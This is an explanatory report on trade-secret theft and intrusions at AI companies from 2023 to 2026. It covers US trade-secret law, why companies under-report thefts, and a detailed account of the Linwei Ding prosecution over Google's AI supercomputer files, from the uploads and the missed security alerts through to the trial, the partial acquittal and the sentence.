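# Trade-secret theft and intrusions at AI companies, 2023–2026

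## What is a trade secret at an AI company, and how does its theft become known?

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not generally know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Companies that develop artificial intelligence have many such secrets, including finished models and details of the methods and machines behind them. Since 2023 a small number of thefts and alleged thefts at these companies have become public. Some involve an insider, meaning an employee or contractor who has authorised access and takes or shares information without permission. Others are intrusions, in which someone gets into a company's systems without authorisation. Nearly everything outsiders know about these events comes from prosecutors, company lawyers, journalists and the companies themselves, who know different things and have different reasons to speak.

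### What an AI company keeps secret

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research organisation RAND, set out the properties that make AI know-how easy or hard to guard. Size matters, but so do the number of staff who need the information for their work, the medium that holds it, and how much an outsider can infer from the finished product. The main kinds of secret differ a good deal in how easily they travel:

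- Model weights are the numbers learned in training, which let whoever holds them run the model. They are large files that a company can keep on a few guarded servers.
- Source code for training and running models is text. It sits on many developers' machines and fits on a laptop or in a personal cloud account.
- Designs for chips, and for the clusters that join thousands of chips into one supercomputer, fill many documents. These are quick to copy and hard to memorise.
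- Training recipes belong to a wider class of algorithmic secrets, meaning unpublished methods for training or running models better or more cheaply. Some take tens of thousands of lines of code to carry out, and others fit into a few sentences of conversation.
- Business and product plans may run to a few pages, or to one meeting that somebody records. They lose much of their value once the company announces the product.

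An earlier RAND report described the weights as the crown jewels of a developer's work. A thief who obtains them can use the model at once. An algorithmic secret doesn't provide a working model, but it can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, which is why Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some of these secrets are worth more than any single set of weights. They note that better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed for a given performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. To profit from such a method, the thief needs chips, data and skilled engineers, or a buyer who has them.

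Even very valuable ideas can be easy to steal. Participants in the RAND study's workshop thought that an idea as important as the transformer, the design underlying most modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. This is the judgement of twenty experts and isn't based on a count of thefts.

### What the law protects

The federal definition of a trade secret, in the U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), covers all types of business, scientific and technical information, in any form. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court for California and other western states, splits the definition into three elements. The information must actually be secret, meaning that it isn't generally known to rivals who could profit from it and they can't readily obtain it by proper means. The owner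 must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also have actual or potential economic value because it is secret.

Under the same instruction, facts that an employee learned at work can be trade secrets even if the employee carries them away only in memory, but personal skills and talents cannot. An engineer who has become good at rescuing failed training runs may therefore use that ability for any employer, but the exact settings that the old employer found for its largest model can be trade secrets. A new combination of public facts can also qualify, so a training recipe may be a secret even if other researchers have published every step.

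Congress did not define "reasonable measures". Briefly's *Fourth Circuit Clarifies 'Reasonable Efforts' Standard for DTSA Trade Secret Protection* describes this as the most contested element in civil cases, because defendants routinely point to the owner's poor security. Lawyers at Kirkland & Ellis, writing in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), give examples such as confidentiality agreements, staff training, passwords and firewalls, locked rooms, and limits on how many people learn the secret. They warn that an owner may lose protection by sharing a secret without precautions among employees who do not need it. Limiting access is difficult for AI developers because many techniques are useful only if many engineers can work with them. A company that opens its internal documents to all staff may speed up its research, but a future defendant could cite that access as evidence that the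 company did not take reasonable measures.

In civil law, the wrong is called misappropriation, which means acquiring, disclosing or using a secret by improper means, such as theft, bribery or breach of a duty of secrecy. Someone who acquires a secret from the original taker is liable only if they knew, or had reason to know, that it was obtained improperly. So proof that an engineer took files from one company does not by itself make the engineer's next employer liable. Reverse engineering (working out a method from a product) and independent discovery are both lawful. The Kirkland & Ellis lawyers add that an AI model's visible output is unlikely to count as a secret unless the terms of use require customers to keep it confidential.

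US federal law provides three main ways to take legal action against someone who takes a trade secret. Congress created two crimes in 1996, theft of trade secrets and economic espionage. Both are set out in the U.S. Code's *§ 1831. Economic espionage*. In 2016 it passed the Defend Trade Secrets Act, which lets owners sue in federal court under the U.S. Code's *§ 1836. Civil proceedings*. *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (Congressional Research Service, 2014) gives the maximum fine for an individual thief. *Quintara Biosciences, Inc. v. Ruifeng Biztech, Inc* (Johnstone, 2025) restates the elements of the civil claim for the Ninth Circuit.

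| | Theft of trade secrets (§ 1832) | Economic espionage (§ 1831) | Civil claim (§ 1836) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who brings it | Federal prosecutors | Federal prosecutors | The secret's owner |
| What they must prove | The defendant knowingly took, copied, sent or received a secret tied to interstate or foreign commerce, meant it to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and intended or knew that this would injure the owner | The defendant knowingly took, copied, sent or received a secret, and intended or knew that this would benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent of one | The owner had a trade secret, the defendant misappropriated it, and this caused or threatened damage |
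| Standard of proof | Beyond a reasonable doubt | Beyond a reasonable doubt | More likely than not |
| Maximum for a person | 10 years in prison and a $250,000 fine | 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine | No prison. Court orders and damages, plus up to twice the damages again for wilful and malicious conduct, and legal fees |
| Maximum for an organisation | A fine of $5 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is greater | A fine of $10 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is greater | As for a person |

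The two crimes involve the same acts but differ in the intent required. Under the Ninth Circuit's *23.15 Theft of Trade Secrets (18 U.S.C. § 1832)*, jurors must look for an intended economic benefit to someone else and an injury to the owner. The Ninth Circuit's *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)* requires neither. Any kind of benefit is enough if the defendant meant it for a foreign state or knew that a foreign state would get it. "Foreign state" includes companies and institutions that a foreign government substantially owns, sponsors or controls. If prosecutors charge an attempt or a conspiracy, they need to show only that the defendant reasonably believed the material was a trade secret, not that it was one.

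A civil court can act faster and has other remedies. In extraordinary circumstances, it can order the seizure of property before the defendant knows about the case. It can also forbid the use of a secret, but it cannot stop a person from taking a new job. Any conditions it puts on the job must be based on evidence of threatened misappropriation, not merely on what the person knows.

### Why a company may say nothing

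Some companies never find out that their trade secrets were stolen. CREATe (2014), a group that worked on trade-secret protection, told a US Senate committee that many companies keep poor track of their secrets, and that even those that track them often do not know when one has been stolen. Companies that do discover a theft usually seem to keep it private. Randy Trzeciak, director of the National Insider Threat Center at Carnegie Mellon University, told the security news site Dark Reading that companies handle about three in four malicious insider incidents internally, without involving the police or the courts.

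Companies under-report breaches partly out of embarrassment. eWeek's *Corporate Espionage Easier and Lucrative as Companies Under-Report Breaches* covers a survey from around 2011 in which about half of the organisations worried about their reputation. Businesses also feared that admitting a weakness would attract other attackers. The suspected beneficiary may also be a customer or partner, and a public accusation would end that relationship.

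Going to court can also endanger the secret. In a case unrelated to AI, the Californian DNA-sequencing company Quintara accused a former business partner, Ruifeng Biztech, of taking nine secrets, including a customer database and software code. The trial judge ordered Quintara to describe each secret precisely at the start of discovery, when each side must hand over evidence to the other. Quintara filed a longer description under seal that listed eleven secrets, and the judge struck out nine of them as too vague. A jury then found for Ruifeng on the only one still in dispute.

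In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit reversed the order that had removed the nine claimed secrets. Federal law, unlike California's, does not require an owner to identify its secrets with particularity at the outset, and whether a description is precise enough is usually decided at summary judgment or trial. The ruling helps owners, but they still face what Johnstone calls a "delicate problem": the more exact the claim, the better a rival can see where the valuable material lies. IPWatchdog's *Beyond State Law* (2025) adds that too much detail in a public complaint could destroy the secret's legal protection. Sealed filings reduce that danger. Owners have a firmer guarantee in criminal cases, where giving information about a secret to the government or the court does not forfeit its protection, though the defence must still see enough to answer the charge.

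A lawsuit costs money and takes up senior engineers' time, and a plaintiff who sues in bad faith may have to pay the other side's legal fees. Reporting the theft to the FBI can be cheaper in the long run, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn, and Michigan State University's *What to Expect When Your Intellectual Property is Stolen* advises contacting law enforcement as soon as practical. But once the company has reported the theft, prosecutors, not the company, decide whether to charge anyone, and the company can no longer be sure of keeping the matter private.

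No general rule requires a company to disclose the loss of a trade secret. US breach-notification laws developed around customers' personal data, and a company that lost technical specifications could usually keep quiet, as eWeek noted. The Securities and Exchange Commission narrowed that gap in 2023 with a rule requiring listed companies to disclose material cyber incidents. The rule doesn't cover privately held companies, and listed companies judge for themselves which incidents are material.

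An owner has three years to file a civil suit from the day it discovered the misappropriation, or should have discovered it with reasonable diligence. A company that stays silent while it waits to see whether a rival's product shows signs of the company's work may miss that deadline.

The same caution hampers research. The IPKat (2021), a blog on intellectual property, observed that companies avoid discussing their secrets even with researchers and policymakers, so governments make policy with little evidence. Some academic work is therefore theoretical, such as *Snatched secrets* (Basuchoudhary and Searle, 2019), which models how a firm decides whether to report a theft.

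### How a case becomes public

The cases that become public do so through a criminal charge, a civil suit, a leak to the press or a statement by the company.

Criminal charges tend to bring the richest evidence, because FBI agents can search homes and seize devices under a warrant, which no company can do. But an indictment is still an allegation, and means only that a grand jury found probable cause after hearing the prosecution's side. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a judge had set a trial for 20 January 2027 for a former OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder in an executive meeting room, so no trial jury will have weighed the accusation before then.

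A guilty verdict carries far more weight, because the defence has been able to challenge the evidence and the jurors have found every element proved beyond a reasonable doubt. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of trade-secret theft and economic espionage. A judge may still grant a post-verdict acquittal if the evidence could not support the conviction. Law360's *When Trade Secret Litigation And Criminal Law Collide* reports that such prosecutions used to be rare, and that Justice Department leaders of both parties have pushed for more of them over the past decade. A rise in charges may therefore reflect the department's priorities as much as a rise in theft.

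A civil complaint is the owner's version of events, written by its lawyers to win the case. It can be specific about file names, dates and transfers, because the company has computer logs, but vague about what the files contained. A judge deciding whether a suit may proceed generally assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, so letting the suit proceed is not a finding that anyone stole anything. A dismissal may mean only that the complaint did not allege enough facts, and the plaintiff can often file a better one. A dismissal with prejudice, however, bars the plaintiff from filing the same claim again.

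A denial needs the same care as an accusation. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Claims Ex-Employee Sent 100+ Secret Device Files to Personal Accounts* (2026) reports OpenAI's allegation that a former employee took confidential files about an unreleased device before returning to Apple. Apple denies this and says its own review found no supporting evidence. Outsiders cannot inspect OpenAI's full records or Apple's review, so they have no good reason yet to believe one company over the other.

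Press leaks can reveal what a company had decided not to make public, such as the 2023 breach of an internal OpenAI forum. The evidence is usually the word of people who were there or heard about it afterwards, and readers rarely see the documents. The sources are often unnamed, sometimes have a grievance, and may know only part of what happened.

A company's statements come from the people with the best access to its logs, but those people also choose what to release. An admission of theft is stronger evidence than a reassurance, because a company has little reason to invent a theft that makes it look careless. A company that reports no sign of stolen weights may have had a theft that its monitoring missed.

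## What did Linwei Ding take from Google, and how was he found out?

Linwei Ding, a mid-level software engineer at Google, copied more than a thousand internal files about the company's AI supercomputers to a personal account while he looked for a job in China and, later, investors there. Because the case went to trial, an unusual amount of the evidence is public. After the guilty verdict in January 2026, the judge threw out the economic espionage counts and sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

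Most of the dates come from the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), which sets out the prosecution's allegations before the trial. The Wire China, a magazine about Chinese business, described the trial evidence in detail. Ding's lawyers agreed that he had taken notes and started a company in China, but they denied that the notes held trade secrets and questioned whether the notes had anything to do with the company.

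### From Google to a start-up of his own

Ding finished college in Dalian, China, in 2010, took a master's degree in California and worked for two chip-design firms there. He started at Google on 13 May 2019. His contract barred him from disclosing Google's confidential information, keeping copies of it after he left, or taking outside work related to Google's business. He wrote software that helped chips run AI work efficiently in Google's data centres, and the job gave him access to documents about the machines and the programs that ran them.

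From his first day, Ding kept notes in the Apple Notes application on his company laptop. Many held text and screenshots from Moma, Google's internal website. In August 2020 he began talking to a recruiter in China, who put him in touch with six companies over the next year and a half, with little success. The delivery company Meituan thought he had too little experience developing graphics chips.

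In May 2022 Ding had a video call with Yuan Ye, who ran Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a young Beijing company. On 21 May he turned 129 of his notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal Google account. He uploaded more in June and July, nearly 600 documents in all by The Wire China's count. From 13 June he received emails about an offer to become Rongshu's chief technology officer, at 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800) plus a bonus and stock. He accepted and did not tell Google.

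Rongshu worked on ways to compute with data that must stay private and also wanted to write software to speed up machine learning. In August Yuan asked Ding about Moma and suggested that he describe it to Rongshu's software team. Ding preferred to wait until he was back in China. He told Yuan that Google's documents were confidential, but that a person's knowledge was not once they had left the job. This was only partly right, because the law can also protect memorised facts.

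Ding flew to China on 29 October 2022 and stayed until 25 March 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month into his stay, and he and Yuan changed their plans. By February they intended to buy many Nvidia chips and build a supercomputer that could train a large language model. They named the project Zhisuan, which means "smart computing", and sought between $5 million and $8 million for it. In April they met three prominent investment firms, all of which declined to invest. One of them, Sinovation Ventures, wanted a fuller explanation of how the system would work.

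Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026) reported that prosecutors argued to the jury that Ding uploaded more Google documents when investors asked for more technical detail. The charges cover uploads up to 17 April 2023, the day Yuan introduced Ding to potential investors as his chief technology officer. The uploads to that account ended on 2 May. The timing suggests a motive, but prosecutors had no evidence that Ding sent the files to anyone.

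Ding resigned from Rongshu in late April and started his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. On 30 May he applied on its behalf to MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up programme. The Justice Department says he had founded the company by that day, while The Wire China reports that he incorporated it in October. Both can be right if he acted as chief executive before he registered the company. Zhisuan planned to sell a cluster management system, software that assigns work to thousands of chips so that they act as one supercomputer.

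Lu Qi, a former head of Microsoft's search engine Bing, founded MiraclePlus, which invests $300,000 in each start-up for a 7% share. Prosecutors said Ding lied to get into MiraclePlus. He sent a video in which, they said, he presented Google's technology as his own. He also named as a reference a Google vice-president who had never met him. An FBI agent testified that Ding used a fake email account to impersonate this executive and had voice-changing software on his computer, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. It is unclear whether he ever used the software on a call.

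Zhisuan had two full-time employees and one part-time. That autumn Ding toured China to meet possible partners, including a state-owned company in Shanghai. He signed the investment agreement with MiraclePlus on 20 November 2023. On 24 November, while still working for Google, he pitched Zhisuan to investors at MiraclePlus's conference in Beijing. One slide described him as one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build a computing platform of tens of thousands of "cards", a Chinese term for AI chips on their circuit boards. Another proposed to replicate Google's platform, upgrade it and adapt it to conditions in China.

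### What the files described

A large AI model does not fit on one chip, so engineers split its training across thousands of chips that work at the same time and exchange results. The Justice Department sorted the secrets in Ding's files into seven categories, which cover the chips, the machines that hold them, the software that coordinates them and the network cards that move data between machines. No category covers model weights. Ding took designs for equipment that trains models, and a buyer would still have needed to build the equipment.

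Two categories concern the tensor processing unit (TPU), the chip Google designs for training and running AI models. Each TPU has four main parts: the TensorCore, which does most of the calculation; the SparseCore, which handles data in which most entries are zero; a part that connects the chip to fast memory; and a part that exchanges data with other TPUs. Ding's files held instruction sets and internal specifications for all four, along with details of the machines and larger systems that Google builds from the chips. The Justice Department's *Indictment* (2024) named two generations of the chip, versions 4 and 6.

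Google also trains models on graphics processing units, or GPUs, which it buys from another company. The secrets here concerned the machines Google designed to hold several GPUs each, and the system it built to connect thousands of them and supply power and cooling. A rival that bought the same GPUs would still have to develop its own machines and system.

Prosecutors described Google's cluster management system as the "brain" of its data centres. It ranks waiting jobs and assigns them to chips, so that a training run gets the thousands it needs. The 2024 charges had a separate count for this software. In 2025 prosecutors divided the secrets differently, with one category for the software that manages groups of TPUs and another for the GPU equivalent. The cluster management software was the closest of everything Ding copied to the product Zhisuan proposed to sell.

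The last two categories concern the SmartNIC, a network card that does much of the work of sending and receiving data that an ordinary card leaves to the server's main processor. Google's version contains a Google-designed component that moves large amounts of data with very little delay. In a training run, chips sit idle while they wait for results from other machines, so a faster network gets more work out of the same chips. Ding had the component's design specifications and the design documents for its software.

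The two sides disagreed about how much the documents would help a competitor. Prosecutors said they would let the holder "skip huge parts of the design process" for a system that took Google more than ten years. Steve Novak, an expert for the defence, found it very implausible that anyone could replicate the system, or even parts of it, from the 105 documents in the case. These opinions are partly compatible, because design documents can spare an engineering team years of failed attempts without being enough to build a supercomputer.

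### How many files he took

Reports of the case give very different totals for what Ding took, because prosecutors revised their count and some figures refer to files and others to pages. Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies* gives the numbers the government used at trial.

| Source | What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department, March 2024 | Files with confidential information that Ding uploaded between May 2022 and May 2023 | More than 500 |
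| Justice Department, February 2025 | The same uploads | More than 1,000 |
| Courthouse News, on the trial | All documents in those uploads | 1,255, or about 14,000 pages |
| Courthouse News, on the trial | Documents that the government said held trade secrets | 105 |
| The Wire China, on the trial | Pages that the government said held trade secrets | 2,425 |

The first two figures are minimums, so both are consistent with the trial count. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026), a report of the opening day, refers to 14,000 files, but the other accounts show that these were pages.

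The 105 documents that decided the case were about 8% of those Ding uploaded, and about 17% of the pages. Prosecutors did not claim the rest as trade secrets, though they could still be confidential under Google's rules. Ding uploaded 55 of the 105 documents in the first three months, around the time of the Rongshu offer. According to prosecutors, he uploaded a second batch in 2023, around the time he founded Zhisuan.

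### Why Google's safeguards raised no alarm

Prosecutors had to prove that Google took reasonable measures to protect its secrets, so the Justice Department listed those measures at length. Google had guards, cameras and badge readers. It identified every device before letting it onto the network and required two-factor authentication at login. These precautions mainly keep strangers out, but Ding was an employee with a badge and a company laptop.

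Google also ran data loss prevention software, which monitored and logged certain transfers out of its network. Ding's uploads were in the company's logs, but the software did not flag them. Matt Linton, a member of the security team, testified that copying and pasting had removed the details the software relied on, such as a document's author and original folder.

The software that tracks uploads and downloads recorded six million events a day, or about two billion a year. Ding's 1,255 documents were a tiny part of that, so an analyst was unlikely to notice the uploads without a reason to look at him in particular.

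Access limits did not stop Ding either. According to the Justice Department, Google restricted its most sensitive information to employees whose duties related to it, and Ding's did. His lawyers disputed that the limits were strict. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported that they told the jury more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the 105 documents, and that Google's confidentiality labelling system was incoherent. The defence had an interest in making Google look careless, but if that number is right, it was not unusual for an engineer to open those documents.

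Google's failure to catch Ding by comparing badge scans with logins is harder to explain. If an employee's badge opened a door in one place while their account was in use somewhere else, Google's system was supposed to send the security team an "Impossible Location Signal". On 4, 6 and 8 December 2023, a former intern of Ding's scanned his badge at his office in California while he was in China, which created the mismatch the system was supposed to detect. The Wire China reported that Google should have known from the laptop's network address that Ding was in China, but failed to flag the discrepancy. The intern testified that employees often scanned badges for each other after Google ordered staff back to the office in 2023. If so, many badge records were unreliable, and an alert might not have seemed urgent.

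Google also told employees to report remote work from abroad, and it automatically limited network access for those who travelled to certain countries, including China. Ding concealed his December trip, and any limit on his account did not stop him from uploading files from China on 2 December. Google's other protections were training and signed promises, which depend on the employee's honesty.

Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Intelligence Agency official who follows Chinese espionage cases, told The Wire China that Google's handling of its insider threat was "horrific". That seems harsh for the 2022 uploads, which looked like ordinary personal notes, but it is fairer for December 2023, when Google had Ding under investigation and let him go.

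### How Google found out

On 2 December 2023 Ding uploaded 66 more files to a second personal account. Google noticed, and because some of the files contained information about its employees, the security team suspected he might be about to leave and recruit colleagues. Prosecutors did not base any charges on this upload, which came more than seven months after the period covered by the charges.

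Bradley Fuller, a senior investigator at Google, questioned Ding by video on 8 December. It was 9 a.m. in California and 1 a.m. in China. Fuller later testified that the room was very dark and that Ding did not seem to be in the office, although the intern scanned Ding's badge there that same day. Ding said he had saved the files as evidence of his work at Google. He denied that he had another job or was looking for one.

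Fuller had Ding sign a "self-deletion affidavit" declaring that he had searched all his devices and accounts for non-public information from his job and permanently destroyed every copy. This was false, since the earlier uploads were still in his first account. Fuller closed the case. The logs that exposed those uploads three weeks later already existed, so a search of Ding's full upload history that day would probably have revealed them.

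On 14 December Ding booked a one-way ticket from San Francisco to Beijing for 7 January. That month he also copied the files from his cloud account to his own computer. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* dates the copying to less than two weeks before he resigned, which was after he signed the affidavit. He returned to California late in the month, and on 26 December he emailed his manager to resign, giving 5 January as his last day. Two days later he tried to open a series of internal documents, some of which he had no permission to view.

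Ding was exposed when Google's security team learned from outside the company about his pitch in Beijing. The Wire China dates this to the night of 28 December, and the Justice Department to about 29 December. The source of the tip is unknown. MiraclePlus had published a summary of the event the day after it took place, including a biography that described Ding's work at Google, so the information had been public for about five weeks.

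Google suspended Ding's network access within an hour. At 7:30 the next morning he entered the campus with a guest badge and tried repeatedly to log in. Around 8:00 he began deleting thousands of PDF files from his work laptop, then emptied the trash folder and removed the voice-changing program. Half an hour later Google locked the laptop remotely, and he left.

The deletions did not hide the uploads, because Google kept its own record of Ding's activity. Investigators searched that record more than nineteen months after the first upload and found the uploads, which ran from May 2022 to May 2023. Many of the file names matched Google's internal code names for its most advanced AI chips. The investigators also watched camera footage from the building's entrance and saw the intern scan Ding's badge.

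### The FBI searches

Google's security staff collected Ding's work laptop and phone from his home on 4 January 2024, and the company referred the case to the FBI the next day. Agents learned that he had a flight to Beijing in two days and hurried to get a search warrant. At about six in the morning on 6 January, at least 18 officers broke down his door, handcuffed him, and took his electronic devices and passport.

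Two agents then took him away in a police car for an interview. Ding said he had taken the notes only for his career and had not tried to sell anything. The agents told him he was not under arrest and did not read him his rights. A judge later ruled that he could not reasonably have thought he was free to leave, and kept the interview out of the trial.

On 13 January the FBI used a second warrant to search the two Google accounts. The first account still contained the files that Ding had declared destroyed five weeks earlier. A grand jury indicted him on 5 March 2024 on four counts of trade-secret theft, and prosecutors added ten more counts in February 2025.

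## What did the courts decide in the Ding case?

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding on all fourteen charges, seven for stealing trade secrets and seven for economic espionage. Seven months later the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, acquitted him of the espionage counts, ruling that prosecutors had not proved that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government, or knew that he would, when he took Google's files. The theft convictions stood, and Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison. Both sides are appealing.

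### From four counts to fourteen

Prosecutors first charged Ding only with theft. Attorney General Merrick Garland announced four counts at an American Bar Association event in March 2024, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*. In February 2025 a grand jury replaced them with fourteen, according to the department's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National In Relation To Alleged Plan*. Prosecutors sorted the secrets into seven categories and attached one theft count and one espionage count to each. The two sets of counts covered the same secrets and differed mainly in what Ding had intended.

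Ding asked Chhabria to dismiss the espionage counts before the trial. His lawyers argued that no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft, and that Ding had never disclosed the secrets. Chhabria refused in June 2025. According to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets*, he read the statute as requiring neither sponsorship nor disclosure, and found that the benefit to a foreign government may also be reputational, strategic or tactical.

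Ding's lawyers also argued that the indictment did not adequately allege an intent to benefit the Chinese government. Prosecutors had offered three theories of that intent. Two relied on Ding's knowledge of China's AI initiatives and his supposed wish to advance the country's AI goals. Chhabria thought these were weak, and called it "dubious" that Ding had meant to benefit the state rather than himself. The third relied on an internal memo from Ding's company that described marketing its services to public universities and municipal governments. Chhabria thought this was enough to let the charges go to trial.

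### The trial

The trial began on 12 January 2026 and lasted 11 days. According to Law360, prosecutors told the jury in their opening that Ding, driven by greed, stole the documents, launched a start-up and then offered Google's secrets to China. This order of events later caused problems for the prosecution.

On 16 January prosecutors called a computer science professor from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to show that Google's technology was not public and was extremely valuable. They also called a foreign policy expert to show that AI is a major priority for the Chinese government. The expert's evidence made it more plausible that Beijing would welcome the technology, but it could not show that Ding had the government in mind when he copied the files.

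In her closing argument, Assistant US Attorney Molly Priedeman said Ding wanted more than his own knowledge and experience could get him, "so he stole, cheated, and lied". She told jurors that his copying and his business activities followed the same timeline, according to Bloomberg Government.

Lora Krsulich, one of Ding's lawyers, told jurors that they were not there to decide whether he had been a bad employee, Bloomberg Government reported. The defence argued that the documents were not trade secrets. Some had no confidentiality notice, and Google had already published some of the information in patents. A technical expert for the defence testified that the documents had minimal value to competitors.

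In the defence's closing argument, Grant Fondo said that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. He said that Ding had apparently intended for months to do things he never did, and that the government was asking the jury to speculate.

The argument about use was legally weaker than it sounds, because taking a trade secret with the required intent is a crime even if the thief never uses it. But if Ding did nothing with the files for more than a year, jurors could reasonably wonder whether he had taken them for a business. In response, prosecutors could point to his pitch to replicate Google's platform. The jury believed the prosecution, and Chhabria later wrote that there was "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had intended to benefit himself and Zhisuan.

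Chhabria kept Ding's FBI interview from the jury, but nearly reversed that decision during the trial. When the defence tried to show that Google and the government were working together against Ding, he warned that this created a "grave danger" that he would let prosecutors use the interview.

The jury had to mark on its verdict form which documents it considered trade secrets. It convicted Ding on every count on 29 January. Bloomberg Government reported that the jury deliberated for three hours. Chhabria let Ding remain free until sentencing because he found that Ding was neither a danger to the public nor a flight risk.

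### Why the judge overturned half the verdict

In February Ding's lawyers asked Chhabria to acquit him on all counts or order a new trial. To decide whether to acquit, a judge asks whether any rational juror could have found each element of the crime proved beyond a reasonable doubt, not whether he would have convicted the defendant himself.

On 29 June, Chhabria denied Ding's request for a new trial and left the theft convictions in place, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) reported. He put off deciding whether prosecutors had proved that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government.

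A defendant must have the criminal intent when committing the act, but the evidence that Ding wanted to work with state bodies dated from months after the uploads.

| Period | What Ding did | How it affected the espionage counts |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to April 2023 | Uploaded the documents on which prosecutors based the charges | This was the theft. The evidence showed an intent to benefit himself and his company |
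| September to November 2023 | Looked for business with Chinese state bodies and promoted his relationships with them | This was the main evidence about the state, but it dates from at least four months after the last charged upload |
| December 2023 | Copied the files from his cloud account to his own computer | By now he had an interest in state customers, but prosecutors had not argued at trial that this copying was a theft |

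Prosecutors could close the gap by showing either that Ding had planned to work with the state from the start or that he committed another theft in December 2023, and they tried to show both.

Assistant US Attorney Casey Boome argued that a reasonable jury could find that Ding was already planning in May 2022 to partner with state bodies. Boome said at a hearing in May 2026 that it would be "remarkable" to rule that no rational juror could think Ding had in mind what he did months later. Chhabria replied that this was "too great a leap", Courthouse News reported.

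Juries often infer an earlier plan from later conduct, but Ding's plans changed a great deal in that period. In May 2022 he was discussing a job at Rongshu, and Zhisuan did not exist, even as a plan. It is hard to see how he could already have intended to sell Zhisuan's services to the state when he made the first uploads. The inference is easier for the uploads of spring 2023, but even for those, prosecutors had little direct evidence.

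The dispute over the December 2023 download was more technical. At the May hearing, Assistant US Attorney Roland Chang described the uploads and the download as "two separate instances of the same crime". Chang said that Ding had no permission to take the documents on either occasion and that each time he meant to benefit someone else.

Chhabria distinguished the uploads from the download. Each upload could be a new theft because Ding took new information each time, while the download only moved information he had already stolen to another medium. The statute gave the government's position some support, since it covers unauthorised copying as well as taking.

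At a second hearing, in June, Priedeman reframed her argument, saying that the uploads and the download were different means of committing one crime, with the same secrets, scheme and goal. On this view, the theft continued into December, by which time Ding was seeking state customers. Chhabria asked how that could be if Ding had completed the crime in April.

Chhabria also objected that the government was making the argument too late, since prosecutors had not told the jury that Ding committed theft when he downloaded the files, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Fondo agreed and said prosecutors could have fixed the problem at trial "with a few sentences". This may be the hardest objection for the government to overcome on appeal, because even if a download can be a second theft, jurors need to know that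 they are deciding whether it was one.

Chhabria acquitted Ding of the seven espionage counts on 20 August. Nothing at trial had indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the Chinese government, or that he intended to give secrets to anyone in it, according to the ruling as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The evidence suggested only that by late 2023 he intended "to make money off the Chinese government". Miller's *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction* (2026) reports that Chhabria called it a rare trial in which prosecutors had won a conviction without enough evidence on one element.

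The remark about making money raises a separate problem from the timing, because a seller who wants only profit can still know that the customer will benefit, and knowledge is enough under the statute. Chhabria himself had ruled in 2025 that "benefit" has a broad meaning and that planned sales to public bodies could support the charge. If an appeals court decided that the theft continued into December, it might therefore find the evidence about state customers sufficient. The acquittal is easier to defend for the uploads themselves.

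Chhabria also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). Two lawyers, Adams and Brown (2026), write in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that in other cases too, a defendant's ineptitude, as well as the timing, can weaken the proof that a theft was for a foreign government. A person who improvises from month to month is less likely to have had a settled plan to help a state.

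The espionage acquittal depended on what Ding intended or knew when he took the files. Prosecutors did not have to prove that he was working for China, but some reports made the ruling sound broader than it was. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, for example, attributed the acquittal to prosecutors' failure to prove that he was.

### The sentence

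When Chhabria came to sentence Ding, only the theft counts remained, which carry the lighter maximum penalties. The argument was then about how much harm the theft had done.

Federal sentencing guidelines recommend longer terms for thefts that cause, or are meant to cause, larger losses. Ding's lawyers argued that Google had lost nothing and that prosecutors could not show he meant to cause financial harm. They therefore calculated a sentencing range of zero to six months and asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026).

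The claim of no loss is consistent with the jury's verdict. Google still had its designs, and the owner of a valuable secret may lose no sales if the thief never uses it. But if courts counted only sales already lost, a thief caught early would face little punishment even for very valuable secrets.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year less one day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He also ordered Ding to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives the fine as $25,000 but otherwise reports the same terms.

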